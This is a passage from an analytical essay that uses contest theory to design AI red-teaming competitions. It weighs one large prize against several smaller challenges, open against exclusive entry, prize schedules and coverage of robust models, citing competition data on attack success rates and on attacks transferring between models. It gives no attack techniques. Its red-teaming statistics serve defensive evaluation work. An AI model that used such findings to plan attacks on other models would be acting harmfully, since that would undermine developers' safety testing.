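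| Four challenges, people choose one | 62,300 | 15,500 |

The shortlist produces a slightly higher best effort than the final because it always admits the two best people, whereas in a two-division contest they may meet in the first round.

Shortlisting depends on how well the organiser can judge skill, which is uncertain in red-teaming. Liu and colleagues tested this by simulating an organiser whose estimate of each person's skill gave 40% weight to random noise. A two-person contest chosen from these estimates still got more from its best entrant than an open contest did, for all three skill distributions they tried. Past results on a platform like the Arena may well be at least that informative about regular entrants, but newcomers have no past results. Liu and colleagues also give an example of a small population in which a shortlist of more than two people works better than a shortlist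 of two.

*Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) helps show the value of announcing the cut-off by modelling a contest without that announcement. In this model, the best contest for total effort gives equal prizes to everyone on the shortlist except the person who comes last. A two-person, winner-take-all contest is still best for individual effort.

A shortlist of two also turns away 18 of the 20 people who wanted to take part. An organiser who shortlists because four smaller challenges might drive away skilled entrants is therefore certain to lose entrants. Shortlisting makes sense for an organiser who has good records and cares only about the best entry, but it is a poor way to find new talent.

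### When luck affects who wins

In the models so far, the person who does the most work always wins. In practice, one red-teamer can work for a week and miss a flaw that another finds in an hour. *The beauty of "bigness"* (Fu and Lu, 2009) asks whether merging contests still increases effort when luck plays a part. In its model, all entrants are equally skilled, and more effort raises a person's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

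Chowdhury and Kim (2017), in *Small, yet beautiful*, set out the simplest version. The organiser draws the winners one at a time, and in each draw a person's chance equals their share of the effort made by everyone still waiting for a prize. In a contest with *N* people, the *k*th prize then produces total effort equal to its value times

1 − 1/*N* − 1/(*N* − 1) − … − 1/(*N* − *k* + 1).

Suppose that 20 equally skilled people compete for four prizes of $25,000. In four separate challenges of five people, each prize produces $25,000 × (1 − 1/5), or $20,000 worth of effort, for a total of $80,000. In one challenge with all four prizes awarded in successive draws, the first draw produces $23,750 worth of effort and the fourth $19,575 worth, and the total is about $86,800. Someone who doesn't win the first draw is still entered in the second, so the same work gives them several chances. A single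 $100,000 prize would produce even more effort, $95,000 worth.

The gain from merging is about 8% in this example, far smaller than in the contests without luck. Fu and Lu prove that merging identical contests increases total effort however effort translates into chances of winning. For contests that differ in size, their proof requires an extra condition on that relationship, which they consider mild. The result also depends on drawing winners one by one. Chowdhury and Kim find the reverse when the organiser selects all the winners at once.

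The assumption of equal skill is more troubling for red-teaming. In *Splitting tournaments*, Leuven, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2010) relax it by allowing two levels of skill, and let people choose between two contests with different prizes. They find that splitting a single contest in this way always lowers total effort, though less skilled people may work harder.

Their formulas show the trade-off in an example with four experts and 16 novices, where each unit of effort costs an expert 50 cents and a novice $1. With a single $100,000 prize, the experts put in 150,000 units in total and the novices none. If the organiser offers $85,000 in one contest and $15,000 in another, there is an equilibrium in which the experts choose the first and the novices the second. The novices then put in about 14,100 units, but the experts' total falls by 22,500. The organiser brings novices into the search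 but gets less effort overall, because the $15,000 has moved to people whose effort costs twice as much.

Luck also strengthens the case for elimination rounds. In *The optimal multi-stage contest*, Fu and Lu (2006) found that adding rounds to one pooled contest increased total effort, whereas in Moldovanu and Sela's model adding a final left it unchanged. In both models, the organiser does best by giving the whole prize to the final winner.

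### The star with a better offer

None of these arguments involves a skilled person choosing not to enter. The entry model gives everyone the same outside option, so the most skilled people enter. That prediction changes for someone with both exceptional skill and an exceptional alternative.

Suppose that one red-teamer is ten times as skilled as anyone else, and that everybody knows it. Her closest rival would never do more than $100,000 worth of work for a $100,000 prize, even if certain to win. She can match that amount of work for $10,000. She can therefore count on a surplus of $90,000, and Siegel (2008), in *All-Pay Contests*, proves that in equilibrium she expects exactly this. More generally, if the prize is *P* and she is *s* times as skilled as the runner-up, her surplus is

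*P* · (1 − 1/*s*).

In the uniform population, splitting the prize barely changed the top person's surplus. But a star has no close rivals, so when the prize falls from $100,000 to $25,000, her surplus falls in proportion, from $90,000 to $22,500.

Now suppose a company offers her $40,000 to test its models privately during the same two weeks. She turns this down to enter the $100,000 challenge. If the organiser instead runs four exclusive challenges of $25,000 each, she accepts the company's offer, because even winning one of them without doing any work would leave her $15,000 worse off. The organiser has lost its most skilled entrant by splitting the same budget.

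Splitting most clearly loses skilled people when their outside offer is less than they would net in the large challenge but more than they could net in any of the small ones. This can happen with a lead smaller than ten to one. Someone with an offer of $40,000 would enter the $100,000 challenge if she were at least 1.67 times as skilled as the runner-up. She would enter one of two $50,000 challenges only if her lead were at least five to one, and she would not enter one of three equal challenges whatever her lead. These figures assume that she may enter only one challenge, since if she could win all of them she would again be competing for $100,000.

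How much work the star does once she enters depends on what her rivals know. If they all know about her, the runner-up stays out nine times in ten, so the star can ease off. Under Siegel's assumptions, and with a runner-up at the top of the ordinary range of skill, she does about 50,000 units of work on average and total effort is about 55,000. That total is less than the 62,300 units that 20 ordinary entrants would do in four challenges without her, but the best single effort is still more than three times as high as in those four challenges. Keeping the star is a good choice for an organiser who needs the deepest possible attack on one model, but a doubtful one for an organiser who wants a broad search.

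The organiser does much better if the other 20 entrants don't know that the star has entered. They then work as they would have without her, and none of them would do more than 95,000 units. She can be certain of winning by doing slightly more than that, at a cost of about $9,500. An organiser who hopes to attract a star to a consolidated challenge therefore has a reason to hide the entry list and the early rankings.

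Combining the challenges keeps her only if one person can win most of the money. A single challenge with four equal prizes of $25,000, limited to one per person, would lose her just as surely as four separate challenges. Because she has a $40,000 offer, the way the prizes are divided matters more to her than the size of the advertised prize pool. Gray Swan's 2025 competition put all its money into one event, but it spread its main leaderboard prizes among as many as 100 people.

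Some experimental evidence supports concentrating the money in this way. NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* reports on a randomized trial that Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons ran with the technology company Thermo Fisher Scientific. Participants proposed innovations for small health-care providers and laboratories in Mexico, competing either for one large prize or for several smaller ones with the same total value. The single prize led to riskier and more novel proposals, especially from teams. A red-teaming organiser looking for new kinds of attack would want the same effect. However, proposing a health-care service is a very different task, and the trial varied the prizes within a contest without testing parallel contests.

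## The case for several smaller challenges

The figures that favour one large challenge are based on the assumption that people can spare a fortieth hour of work as easily as the first. In practice, they give up an evening of television for the early hours and sleep for the late ones. If each extra hour is harder to spare than the last, a $100,000 prize mainly draws hard-to-spare hours from a few strong people, while four prizes of $25,000 draw easier-to-spare hours from many more.

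### When each extra hour costs more than the last

Moldovanu and Sela give an example in which splitting a contest raises total effort. Six people compete, and each one's cost rises with the square of effort. Total effort is 2.10 units when all six compete for one prize, and 2.43 when two groups of three each compete for half of it. They explain that strong contestants already work at a high marginal cost, so pushing them harder yields little. They also prove that if a split raises total effort under one convex cost function, it does so under any more convex one. They find no general ranking of single and split contests, because the result depends on both the cost curve and the spread of skill.

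The 20-person example can be reworked in the same way. Suppose that *e* units of effort cost someone with skill *v*

*e*²/*v* dollars.

For the most skilled person possible, 100 units of work then cost $10,000 and 200 units cost $40,000. Skill is still uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each person enters one winner-take-all challenge.

Changing the cost curve in this way changes only how much work a dollar's worth of effort produces. People still weigh the same prizes against the same rivals, so it doesn't affect who enters, which challenge they choose, how many dollars' worth of effort they put in or who wins. The predictions about entry therefore still hold, but the comparison of total effort, measured by the work done, is reversed.

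| Skill | Effort, one challenge | Effort, four challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the top) | 308 | 141 |
| 0.9 | 107 | 104 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 26 |
| Expected total for 20 people | 560 | 800 |

For any budget *R*, the split raises total effort by 43%, from 1.77√*R* to 2.53√*R*. With linear costs, the same split reduced total effort by 31%. The top person's effort falls from 0.97√*R* to 0.45√*R*. Their cost of effort falls to about a fifth of what it was, but they still do nearly half as much work as before, because the hours they give up are the most costly ones.

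All of the gain comes from people outside the top fifth of the population. They do 48 units of work in the single challenge, where most of them have no real prospect of winning, and 377 in the four smaller ones. The top fifth do less work in the smaller challenges, 423 units instead of 512. The developer of a robust model may learn little from the extra work by less skilled red-teamers, because Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks which beat a weak model can fail completely on a robust one.

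Splitting the challenge can raise total effort even if costs rise less steeply than quadratically. In this example, the split breaks even when doubling the work costs about 2.5 times as much. The threshold is higher when top talent is scarcer. In the unequal population, where skill is the cube of a uniform random number, it is about 3.7 times. Quadratic costs, under which doubling the work costs four times as much, are just above that threshold, and the split then raises total effort by 5%.

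Splitting a challenge works better with a larger pool of entrants. With 100 people, uniformly distributed skill and quadratic effort costs, splitting one challenge into four raises total effort by about 90%. Each small challenge still has a strong field, so the main effect is that each of the four prizes draws about half as much work as the single prize would, despite being a quarter of the size.

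Convex costs give an organiser less reason to split a challenge if the goal is one exceptional break. In the 20-person example, the best entrant's expected effort still falls from 205 units to 124, a 40% drop compared with two-thirds under linear costs. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) finds more generally that, in contests with many entrants, an organiser who wants to maximize the highest efforts should offer a small number of prizes, each as large as possible, whatever the shape of costs.

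### When the organiser picks the winners together

Fu and Lu's result that merging contests raises effort depends on drawing the winners one at a time. Chowdhury and Kim get the opposite result by changing how the organiser picks winners.

In one procedure, the organiser picks all the winners at once, and each possible group of winners has a chance of selection proportional to its members' combined effort. Suppose 20 people compete for four prizes, and 19 of them work equally hard while one does nothing. The idle person still wins a prize about 16% of the time, because the other three members' effort gives the group a chance of selection. Working as hard as everyone else would raise that chance only to 20%. When the organiser draws winners one at a time, the idle person never wins.

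With so little to gain from working, people do much less of it. If *n* people compete for *k* equal prizes of value *P*, total effort is worth

*P* · (*n* − *k*)/*n*.

With 20 people and four prizes of $25,000, entrants put in only $20,000 worth of effort in total if the winners are drawn as a group, compared with about $86,800 if they are drawn one at a time. Four separate challenges still produce $80,000 worth because each has only one winner, so nobody can benefit from a fellow winner's effort.

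Chowdhury and Kim find the same free-riding when the organiser removes losers one at a time until only the prizewinners are left. At each step, an entrant needs only to belong to the group that survives. With equal prizes, this procedure yields exactly as much effort as choosing the winners together. With unequal prizes it does somewhat better, because the survivors still have to compete for the larger ones. Take four people and two prizes, of $60,000 and $40,000:

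| Arrangement | Value of total effort |
|---|---|
| One contest, winners drawn in turn | $61,700 |
| Two contests of two people, one prize each | $50,000 |
| One contest, losers removed in turn | $35,000 |
| One contest, winners chosen together | $25,000 |

If the first prize were more than twice the second, the best use of small contests would be to drop the second prize and have all four people compete for the first.

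Most red-teaming challenges look more like the first row of the table than the last. On a leaderboard that ranks people by their breaks, someone who has broken nothing can't place, however well the others do. The leaderboards in Gray Swan's 2025 competition worked this way. Group selection is closer to a jury that picks the best *collection* of ten reports and pays all ten contributors equally. A thin report can get in because it fits well with nine good ones. Removing losers in turn is like a series of weekly cuts in which the judges only identify the weakest entrants, and everyone who lasts to the end shares the money.

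An organiser who uses rules like these has a good reason to split the challenge, but changing the rules would be better still. Chowdhury and Kim rank one contest with winners drawn in turn first, separate contests second, and one contest with winners chosen together last. If the organiser can't change how the judges choose, splitting is the remedy, and the best arrangement has one prize in each challenge, provided that each has at least two entrants. If the organiser can run only two challenges for 20 people and four equal prizes, the most productive division has about seven people competing for one prize and the other 13 for three.

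### Covering every model

So far, we have assumed that a unit of effort is equally useful wherever a person spends it. But an organiser with four models to test cares where the work goes, and under a single ranking, entrants can end up spending nearly all their effort on one model.

Suppose a skilled person needs one hour to break the weakest of the four models and 20 hours to break the most robust. If the ranking counts all breaks equally, 20 hours of work earns 20 points on the weak model and one on the robust model. If it counts only each person's best break on any model, people will look for serious flaws where they are easiest to find. Either way, they will concentrate on the weakest model. The organiser may spend $100,000 learning about a model whose developer already knew it was weak, and then mistake the lack of breaks elsewhere for robustness.

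Separate challenges reserve some of the prize money for each model. In the standard contest model, difficulty then doesn't even affect which challenge people choose. If progress on the robust model takes everyone 20 times as much effort, it slows each entrant and their rivals equally, so a $25,000 prize for the best result is as attractive there as anywhere else.

That reasoning no longer holds if a prize requires at least one successful break. Suppose everyone has an outside option of $1,000, and a minimal break takes $1,000 worth of work on the weak model and $9,000 on the robust one. By the earlier formula for entry, a $25,000 prize attracts an average of 2.5 people to the weak model and 0.9 to the robust one, with a 40% chance that nobody tries the robust model. Attracting an average of 2.5 people to the robust model would take a $125,000 prize. Equal prizes therefore produce unequal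 coverage, so an organiser who splits the budget should put more of it on the models that are hardest to break.

*Joint vs. Separate Crowdsourcing Contests* (Hu and Wang, 2017) compares two ways for a firm to have outsiders design a product with several parts. In a joint contest, each person submits a complete design and the best one wins. In separate contests, people compete on each part, and the firm combines the best parts even if they come from different people. Separate contests can weaken the incentive to work, so the joint contest is sometimes better. But separate contests give the better expected result when luck plays a large enough part in performance or there are enough contestants.

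Splitting a challenge helps more when luck plays a larger role and more people enter, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a person's result on each of four parts is pure luck, with a standard deviation of one point. If 20 people each submit a complete design, the best design scores 3.7 points above average. If five people work on each part and the firm combines the four winning parts, the result scores 4.7. With 100 people, the best complete design scores 5.0 and the combined design scores 7.9, because one person is less likely to have the best luck on all four parts. If the standard deviation were a tenth as large, the advantage of splitting with 20 people would shrink from about 0.9 points to 0.09, and even a small loss of effort would outweigh it.

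Breaking AI models involves a good deal of luck and insight, which seems to favour separate contests. But the product comparison is misleading in one respect, because a firm running a joint contest picks one complete design, whereas the organiser of a red-teaming challenge keeps every break that anyone finds. If all 20 people had time to attempt all four models properly, the organiser could take the best result on each, for a combined score of 7.5 points, compared with 4.7 from four exclusive groups of five. The coverage argument for separate challenges therefore depends on whether entrants in a single challenge would crowd onto the weaker models and leave the robust ones almost untouched. The argument is weak if the scoring gets people to try them all.

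The working-paper version of Hu and Wang also considers running the parts one after another, with each group building on the best work so far. A red-teaming organiser could do the same by showing entrants the successful attacks from earlier rounds. This would save them from rediscovering known flaws but would spread working attacks to everyone who signs up.

### Several prizes inside one challenge

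A single challenge can have several prizes, which answers much of this argument. The single challenge whose prizes start at $25,000 and fall by a quarter at each place still matches the four-way split under quadratic costs, with both producing 800 units of effort. Convex costs are a reason to spread the money over more winners, but an organiser can do that without splitting the challenge.

The organiser can do slightly better than the split. Olszewski and Siegel show that when effort costs are convex and there are many entrants, the most productive contest has many prizes that shrink gradually down the ranking. Raising a prize makes entrants near that rank compete harder, until their extra effort offsets the extra prize money. But everyone ranked above them can ease off, because they now lose less by falling a place or two. With quadratic costs, the marginal cost of effort starts near zero,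 so even a tiny prize draws enough effort from weak entrants to make up for the slack above them, and nearly everyone should therefore win something.

Olszewski and Siegel solve the case of uniform skill and quadratic costs exactly. In their solution, the top prize is four times the average prize money per entrant. Applied to 20 people and $100,000, it pays about $20,000 for first place, $16,800 for second and $2,500 for tenth, and only the last three people get nothing.

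| Arrangement (20 people, quadratic costs) | Total effort | Effort at the top of the skill range | Best entrant's expected effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One challenge, winner-take-all | 560 | 308 | 205 |
| Four challenges, winner-take-all | 800 | 141 | 124 |
| One challenge, each prize a quarter smaller than the last | 800 | 141 | 124 |
| One challenge, prizes that maximize total effort | 816 | 122 | 111 |

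The best single challenge beats the split by 2%, but designing it requires good estimates of the cost curve and the distribution of skill, neither of which anybody has measured for red-teamers. An organiser who gets the prizes slightly wrong could easily lose that advantage.

People who value each additional dollar less than the last also work hardest for many graded prizes, even if their effort costs are linear. This is because a large prize adds less to its winner's well-being than the same money would add if it were split among several people lower down. Olszewski and Siegel warn against attributing the result to a dislike of gambling, since people in a large contest can predict quite well which prize they will win. In one of their examples, half the entrants win nothing and the top prize is six times the average prize money per entrant, or $30,000 in the 20-person case.

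#### When the entrants are equally skilled

Combining the challenges is harder to defend when everyone is equally skilled and knows it. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) study this case with convex effort costs. They find that effort always falls when the organiser makes prizes more unequal, adds entrants or scales up the competition. They apply this to firms, which may get more work from employees by holding promotion contests within divisions instead of across the whole company.

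Scaling up means increasing the numbers of people and prizes together, for example by merging four challenges into one and keeping all four prizes. Suppose 20 equally skilled people have quadratic costs, and each can do 100 units of work for $10,000. Four separate groups of five, each with a $25,000 prize, produce 1,054 units in total. One group of 20 with the same four prizes produces 851, and one group of 20 with a single $100,000 prize produces 602. People spend $100,000 worth of effort in every case, but the larger contests spread it less evenly, which reduces the total output because each extra unit of work costs a person more than the last. The effort is uneven because, with 20 people and four prizes, a small difference in work near the level of the fourth-hardest worker decides who wins a prize, so people tend either to work very hard or to do hardly anything.

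Even here, a single challenge could beat parallel ones by paying 19 equal prizes and nothing to whoever came last, which would produce about 1,406 units. Fang and colleagues point out that their results fit workplaces that pay everyone alike and dismiss the worst performer. An open red-teaming challenge could hardly copy this rule, since anyone could sign up a friend to come last. Without it, parallel challenges have a real advantage when entrants are nearly equal in skill. Results in the Arena, where a few people have had a disproportionate influence, suggest that red-teamers are not nearly equal.

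#### Prizes for effort and prizes for attendance

Dividing the prize money can reduce effort when effort costs are linear. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* considers organisers who each have a fixed budget and compete for the same people. An organiser who wants the most total effort, or the most effort from the best entrant or the top few, should offer a single prize whatever the other organisers do. An organiser who wants as many entrants as possible above some skill level should instead divide the money equally among the first several places. The number of prizes should maximise the expected winnings of a person exactly at that skill level.

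Suppose two organisers have $50,000 each and there are 20 potential entrants, whose skills are drawn from a uniform distribution. Each organiser wants people from the top quarter of that distribution, which contains five people on average. If both offer a single prize, each attracts an average of 2.5 of them. If one switches to five equal prizes of $10,000, it attracts 3.2 and its rival attracts 1.8.

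The organiser gains some strong entrants but loses everyone in the top 8% of the population to the rival challenge, where they can expect to win more than $10,000. Total effort in the organiser's challenge falls by about 30%. The gain in attendance also disappears if the rival switches to the same prizes.

*The Allocation of Prizes in Crowdsourcing Contests* describes the same pattern, in which more able people prefer single-prize contests and less able people prefer contests with several prizes. But it argues that, under certain conditions, an organiser competing with others should offer several prizes even if the goal is to maximize total or highest effort. This conflicts with the theorem in *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests*, which holds for any distribution of skill but requires linear costs. Sorting by ability is therefore not enough to justify several prizes. An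 organiser would need another reason, and the most plausible one for red-teaming is convex costs.

Competition between organisers may not make them more generous to entrants. *From monopoly to competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In its model, an organiser who makes a contest less demanding draws entrants away from the other contests. Those contests become less crowded and so more attractive, and the organiser has to leave its own entrants still better off to keep them. That gain comes out of a fixed prize, so the organiser ends up with less effort than before. The contest that extracts the most effort when there is only one organiser therefore remains an equilibrium when there are several, and in many cases that contest is winner-take-all.

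The result applies to identical contestants with linear costs who know how many rivals they face. Deng and colleagues give examples in which it fails when contestants differ or costs are not linear, and both conditions are likely in red-teaming. If four developers ran their own challenges, each might well choose to offer several prizes.

#### A prize for each model

None of these prize schedules solves the coverage problem. A single ranking with 17 graded prizes draws entrants to the weakest model as much as a ranking with one prize does, because every place depends on the same points. To get work on all four models, the organiser has to change what earns points or set aside money for each model. Gray Swan's 2025 competition did some of this within one event by offering bounties for breaking particular models.

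An organiser could go further and offer a $25,000 prize for the best result on each of the four models within one challenge. If each person had to choose one model, entry and effort would be the same as in four separate challenges. The design would differ in substance only if people could compete for more than one prize.

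## Whether red-teamers may enter more than one challenge

Letting people enter all four challenges undoes much of what splitting the money did in the earlier examples. In the standard model with 20 people, linear costs and a $25,000 prize for the best entry in each challenge, the most skilled person now wins all four prizes. Everyone does a quarter as much work in each challenge as they would for a single $100,000 prize, so total effort is 90,500 units, the same as in the single challenge. Total effort was 62,300 units when each person had to choose one challenge.

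Letting people enter every challenge also removes the extra entrants. With an outside option of $1,000 and a large pool, four exclusive challenges attracted 12.9 people, because the weakest of them could hope to be alone in one. If the stronger entrants are in every challenge, the weakest person wins a prize only if nobody else enters at all, as with a single $100,000 prize. So 4.6 people enter, and all of them work on all four models.

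### Luck and shared costs

Those calculations leave out luck, and any saving from working on several similar problems at once. Körpeoğlu, Korpeoglu and Hafalır (2020), in *Parallel Innovation Contests*, include both. They compare exclusive contests with non-exclusive ones, where each person may enter them all. In their main model everyone is equally skilled, and each contest is winner-take-all. The version behind most of their worked examples sets

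quality of an entry = θ · ln(*e*) + luck,

where *e* is effort and θ measures how much effort matters. Each person has a separate draw of luck in each contest, and α measures how widely those draws vary.

Someone who puts efforts *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on into several contests bears a total cost of

*c* · (*e*₁^*p* + *e*₂^*p* + …)^*b*.

Within a single contest, cost rises with effort to the power *bp*, which is at least 1, so each extra unit of effort adds at least as much cost as the one before. Because *b* is less than 1, entering several contests together has a lower total cost than the sum of entering each alone. A literature search, for example, may be useful in several contests on the same subject. If *b* is 0.9, putting the same effort into each of four contests has 3.5 times the cost of entering one, and if *b* is 0.5, it has twice the cost. Each person also has a limit on total cost,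 which can represent the time they have available.

The main theorem is that organisers do better on average with non-exclusive contests when luck matters enough. An exclusive contest has fewer entrants, and each works harder because their effort does more to change their chance of winning. A non-exclusive contest has more entrants, so the luckiest is likely to be luckier, and this advantage grows as luck varies more. The result also holds when luck multiplies the effect of effort instead of adding to it.

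A second theorem shows that as the number of non-exclusive contests grows, each organiser's profit rises up to some point and then falls. Adding contests lets people spread their costs over more of them, but once people reach their limit on total effort, each new contest takes work away from the others. In an example with 100 people, they reach that limit when there are more than four contests, yet profit keeps rising until there are eight. The most profitable number is higher when luck matters more.

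Sponsors may disagree about the entry rule if their contests differ. Körpeoğlu and colleagues show that open entry is better on average if luck plays a large role in some of the contests, but an organiser whose own contest depends mainly on effort can still be worse off. The developer of an easily broken model might therefore prefer exclusive challenges, while the developer of a robust one might prefer open entry.

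### When the total prize money is fixed

These theorems cover a slightly different problem from the one facing an organiser with $100,000. In the paper, a coordinator chooses the size of every award and counts the awards as a cost. With the logarithmic effort function and a limit on effort that doesn't bind, the best award per contest doesn't depend on the number of contests, so four contests pay out four times as much as one. Part of the benefit of adding contests therefore comes from the extra money. An organiser who splits a fixed total across four contests has to cut each prize to a quarter.

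The same model can be solved for a fixed budget *R*. Suppose *N* people enter a challenge and luck follows a Gumbel distribution with scale α, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail. The best of their *N* draws of luck is then, on average, α · ln *N* above the mean of a single draw. If everyone works equally hard, a small improvement in one person's entry raises their chance of winning by (*N* − 1)/(α*N*²) per unit of quality.

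With *M* non-exclusive challenges, everyone enters all of them for prizes of *R*/*M*. People add effort until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

(*R*/*M*) · (*N* − 1)/(α*N*²) · θ/*e* = *cbp* · *M*^(*b* − 1) · *e*^(*bp* − 1).

Solving for *e* shows that effort in each challenge is proportional to *M*^(−1/*p*). The number of entrants, and so the luck of the best one, is the same as in a single challenge. The best entry in each challenge is therefore worse than in the single challenge by

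(θ/*p*) · ln *M*.

With exclusive challenges, each has *N*/*M* people competing for *R*/*M*. The prize is smaller, but there are fewer rivals in the same proportion, so the two effects on effort nearly cancel. What the organiser loses is draws of luck. The best of *N*/*M* draws averages α · ln(*N*/*M*), which is lower than before by

α · ln *M*.

The table applies this to 20 people and a budget of $100,000, with θ = 1, *p* = 2, α = 1 and *b* = 0.9.

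| | One challenge | Four, non-exclusive | Four, exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in each | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Effort per person in each, relative to one challenge | 100% | 50% | 91% |
| Quality lost through less effort | 0 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Quality lost through fewer draws of luck | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Expected surplus per person | $2,360 | $2,360 | $2,780 |

The standard deviation of luck here is 1.28. Each challenge loses about half of that under open entry, because people divide their effort among the challenges. Under exclusive entry, 15 of the 20 people never try a given model, so each challenge loses more than one standard deviation. The 0.10 correction is small and shrinks as the pool grows.

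Under open entry, each person's expected surplus is the same as with one challenge, because they have the same chance of the same total winnings and put in the same total effort. In this model, then, dividing a fixed budget among open challenges gives nobody a reason to stay away, whatever their outside option. This holds even with the limit on effort. If people reach their limit in the single challenge, they also reach it across the four, and the loss of quality is still (θ/*p*) · ln *M*.

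Setting θ equal to α, as in the table, amounts to treating a red-teamer's effort as a number of independent attempts, of which only the best counts. The best of *e* draws from a Gumbel distribution is on average α · ln *e* higher than a single draw, so θ equals α. In that case, because *p* is greater than 1, open entry always does less damage than exclusive entry.

Exclusive entry would be better only if θ/*p* were larger than α, which means that luck hardly matters. But the equations stop being valid before that point. In an example with 100 people and five contests, Körpeoğlu and colleagues show exclusive entry becoming the better rule when α falls a little below 1. By their own formulas, people in the non-exclusive contests would then be spending about 13% more on effort than they could expect to win, so they would do better not to enter. When the paper extends the model to people of different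 skill, it assumes that *bp*α is at least θ, which rules out such cases and also makes α larger than θ/*p*. Exclusive contests may still be better with other kinds of luck or effort, but this example is weak evidence for them.

These losses are all for the best entry in *each* challenge. An organiser who only wants the best break on any model would do better by 0.69 with four open challenges than with one, because the 20 people would have 80 draws of luck. That advantage assumes the single challenge is a single problem. If it covers four models, each person can make four attempts at its prize too.

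### The star's choice under open entry

The star took the $40,000 offer when she could win only one $25,000 prize. If she may enter all four challenges, she nets $22,500 from each, or $90,000 in total. This is the same as she would net from one large challenge, so she turns the offer down.

Winning all four takes no more work than winning the single prize, because her rivals do less in each. Time is a problem only if every challenge requires a minimum number of hours regardless of its prize, perhaps because its scenarios are open only briefly. If she has time for two challenges, she nets $45,000 and still enters, but if she has time for only one, she takes the offer.

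Set-up costs could also drive her away. Suppose each challenge costs her a fixed amount before she can attempt a break. At $5,000 each, she nets $70,000 from the four challenges, compared with $85,000 from the single one. Above $12,500 each, she nets less than $40,000 from the four and goes to work for the company.

Ordinary entrants give up at a much lower set-up cost. In the 20-person example with luck, each has an expected surplus of $2,360, so entering all four challenges stops paying once set-up costs more than about $590 per challenge. In the paper's own setting, where each additional contest brings its own award, such a cost never limits how many contests people enter if the effect of effort is logarithmic and one contest is worth entering. Under a fixed budget, each additional challenge adds a set-up cost but no prize money.

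Set-up probably takes more work now that the targets are agents. Fredrikson told Kahn that their test environments take much more expertise to configure. How much splitting adds to that work depends on what the challenges have in common. Four challenges with the same platform, kind of agent and judging might need little more preparation than one, but if four developers each used their own platform and rules, preparation could easily have to start from scratch for each. Gray Swan advertises its small weekly challenges partly by saying that they connect directly to techniques people will need in later prize competitions, which suggests that much of the learning carries over within the Arena.

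Consolidating challenges does not necessarily reduce the preparation entrants need. If a consolidated challenge runs four models in four unfamiliar environments, anyone who wants to test every model still has to learn all four environments.

### Is breaking a model low-novelty work?

Körpeoğlu and colleagues advise organisers to use exclusive contests when they want "low-novelty solutions", and one of their examples is finding bugs in software. They learned from interviews at Topcoder, a platform for programming contests, that it designs its routine development challenges to keep each person on a single contest. In its algorithm challenges, which call for more inventive solutions, people often work on several at once.

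If red-teaming resembles bug-finding, exclusive entry looks attractive. Much of the work may consist of patiently trying known methods against each new target. Dziemian and colleagues found nearly identical attacks across models, which fits this description. Under open entry, someone with one good method might win all four prizes, and the organiser would pay $100,000 for a single discovery. Exclusive entry guarantees four different winners. The organiser can then rerun each successful attack on the other three models, which takes little work.

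But low novelty in this model means that effort predicts the result well, and the evidence on AI agents doesn't fully fit that. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on the most robust model to 8.5% on the least. The number of breaks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that success became easier or harder over the weeks. That looks like a long series of draws with a small chance of success, which is close to the case where θ equals α. But these figures pool many people's attempts, so some skilled individuals may have improved while others gave up, without the totals showing it.

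Rerunning attacks is also a poor substitute for letting people move between models. An exact copy may fail where an adapted version would work, and entrants in that competition could see what had succeeded on one model and adapt it for another. Attacks carry over mainly from robust models to weaker ones, a pattern that CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post by NIST's AI centre, also reports. An organiser would therefore most want the people who have broken the hardest model to try all the others, but exclusive entry would confine them to that one.

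#### When methods carry over

The saving across contests, *b*, gives a way to measure how much carrying over matters. Suppose that *bp* stays at 1.8, so that extra work within one challenge always becomes more expensive at the same rate, while the saving across challenges varies. With θ = 1 and four open challenges, the results are:

| Cost of equal work on all four, compared with one | Quality lost in each challenge |
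|---|---|
| 4 times (nothing carries over) | 0.77 |
| 3.5 times | 0.69 |
| 2 times | 0.39 |
| The same (everything carries over) | 0 |

Exclusive entry costs about 1.4 or 1.5 in every row, because someone confined to one challenge can't save anything by reusing a method in another. The more a method carries over between models, the stronger the case for open entry, at least if the organiser wants the best result on each model. The case is less clear if the organiser wants to find different kinds of flaws, because when the same insight works on every model, the four results may be excellent but nearly identical.

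He, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Effort Decisions in Contests with Shared Attributes*, model the overlap in more detail. Each contest in their model rewards a mix of attributes, such as skills or kinds of preparation, and people choose how much effort to put into each attribute. Two contests are positively correlated if the easiest way to improve in one also helps in the other, negatively correlated if it hurts, and uncorrelated if it makes no difference. Contests that share attributes can still be uncorrelated, because an attribute that helps in both may be offset by another that helps in one but hurts in the other.

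When luck plays no part and contestants are identical, people treat two positively correlated contests as one and try to win both. They treat uncorrelated contests separately. With negatively correlated contests, they have to trade one off against the other, and they vary their choices so that rivals can't predict them. The first result means that open red-teaming challenges on closely related models are effectively a single competition, so splitting the prize among them should have little effect on entry or effort.

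The measure of correlation is symmetric, so if the best preparation for the robust model helps on the weak one, the best preparation for the weak model must also help on the robust one. The one-way pattern that CAISI reports doesn't fit this. Practice on a weak model may still build useful skills, even if none of the attacks it produces work elsewhere. But an organiser shouldn't assume that entrants attracted to the weak model's challenge will help on the robust one.

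He and colleagues also find that open entry can discourage effort when people differ in how well their abilities carry over from one contest to another. If everyone knows how their rivals compare, only those whose abilities have the highest or second-highest correlation between the contests put in any effort. A red-teamer whose methods work on every model could therefore discourage specialists who might have found something different on one of them. If people don't know how their rivals compare, everyone has a chance of winning each contest. Limiting each person to one challenge protects the specialists, and hiding the rankings until the end might too.

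Open entry seems better for robust models, because success is rare and partly a matter of luck, and what people learn from trying is useful elsewhere. Exclusive entry makes more sense for a routine check of several weak models, where the organiser mainly wants different people to do a known job on each.

### What current competitions allow

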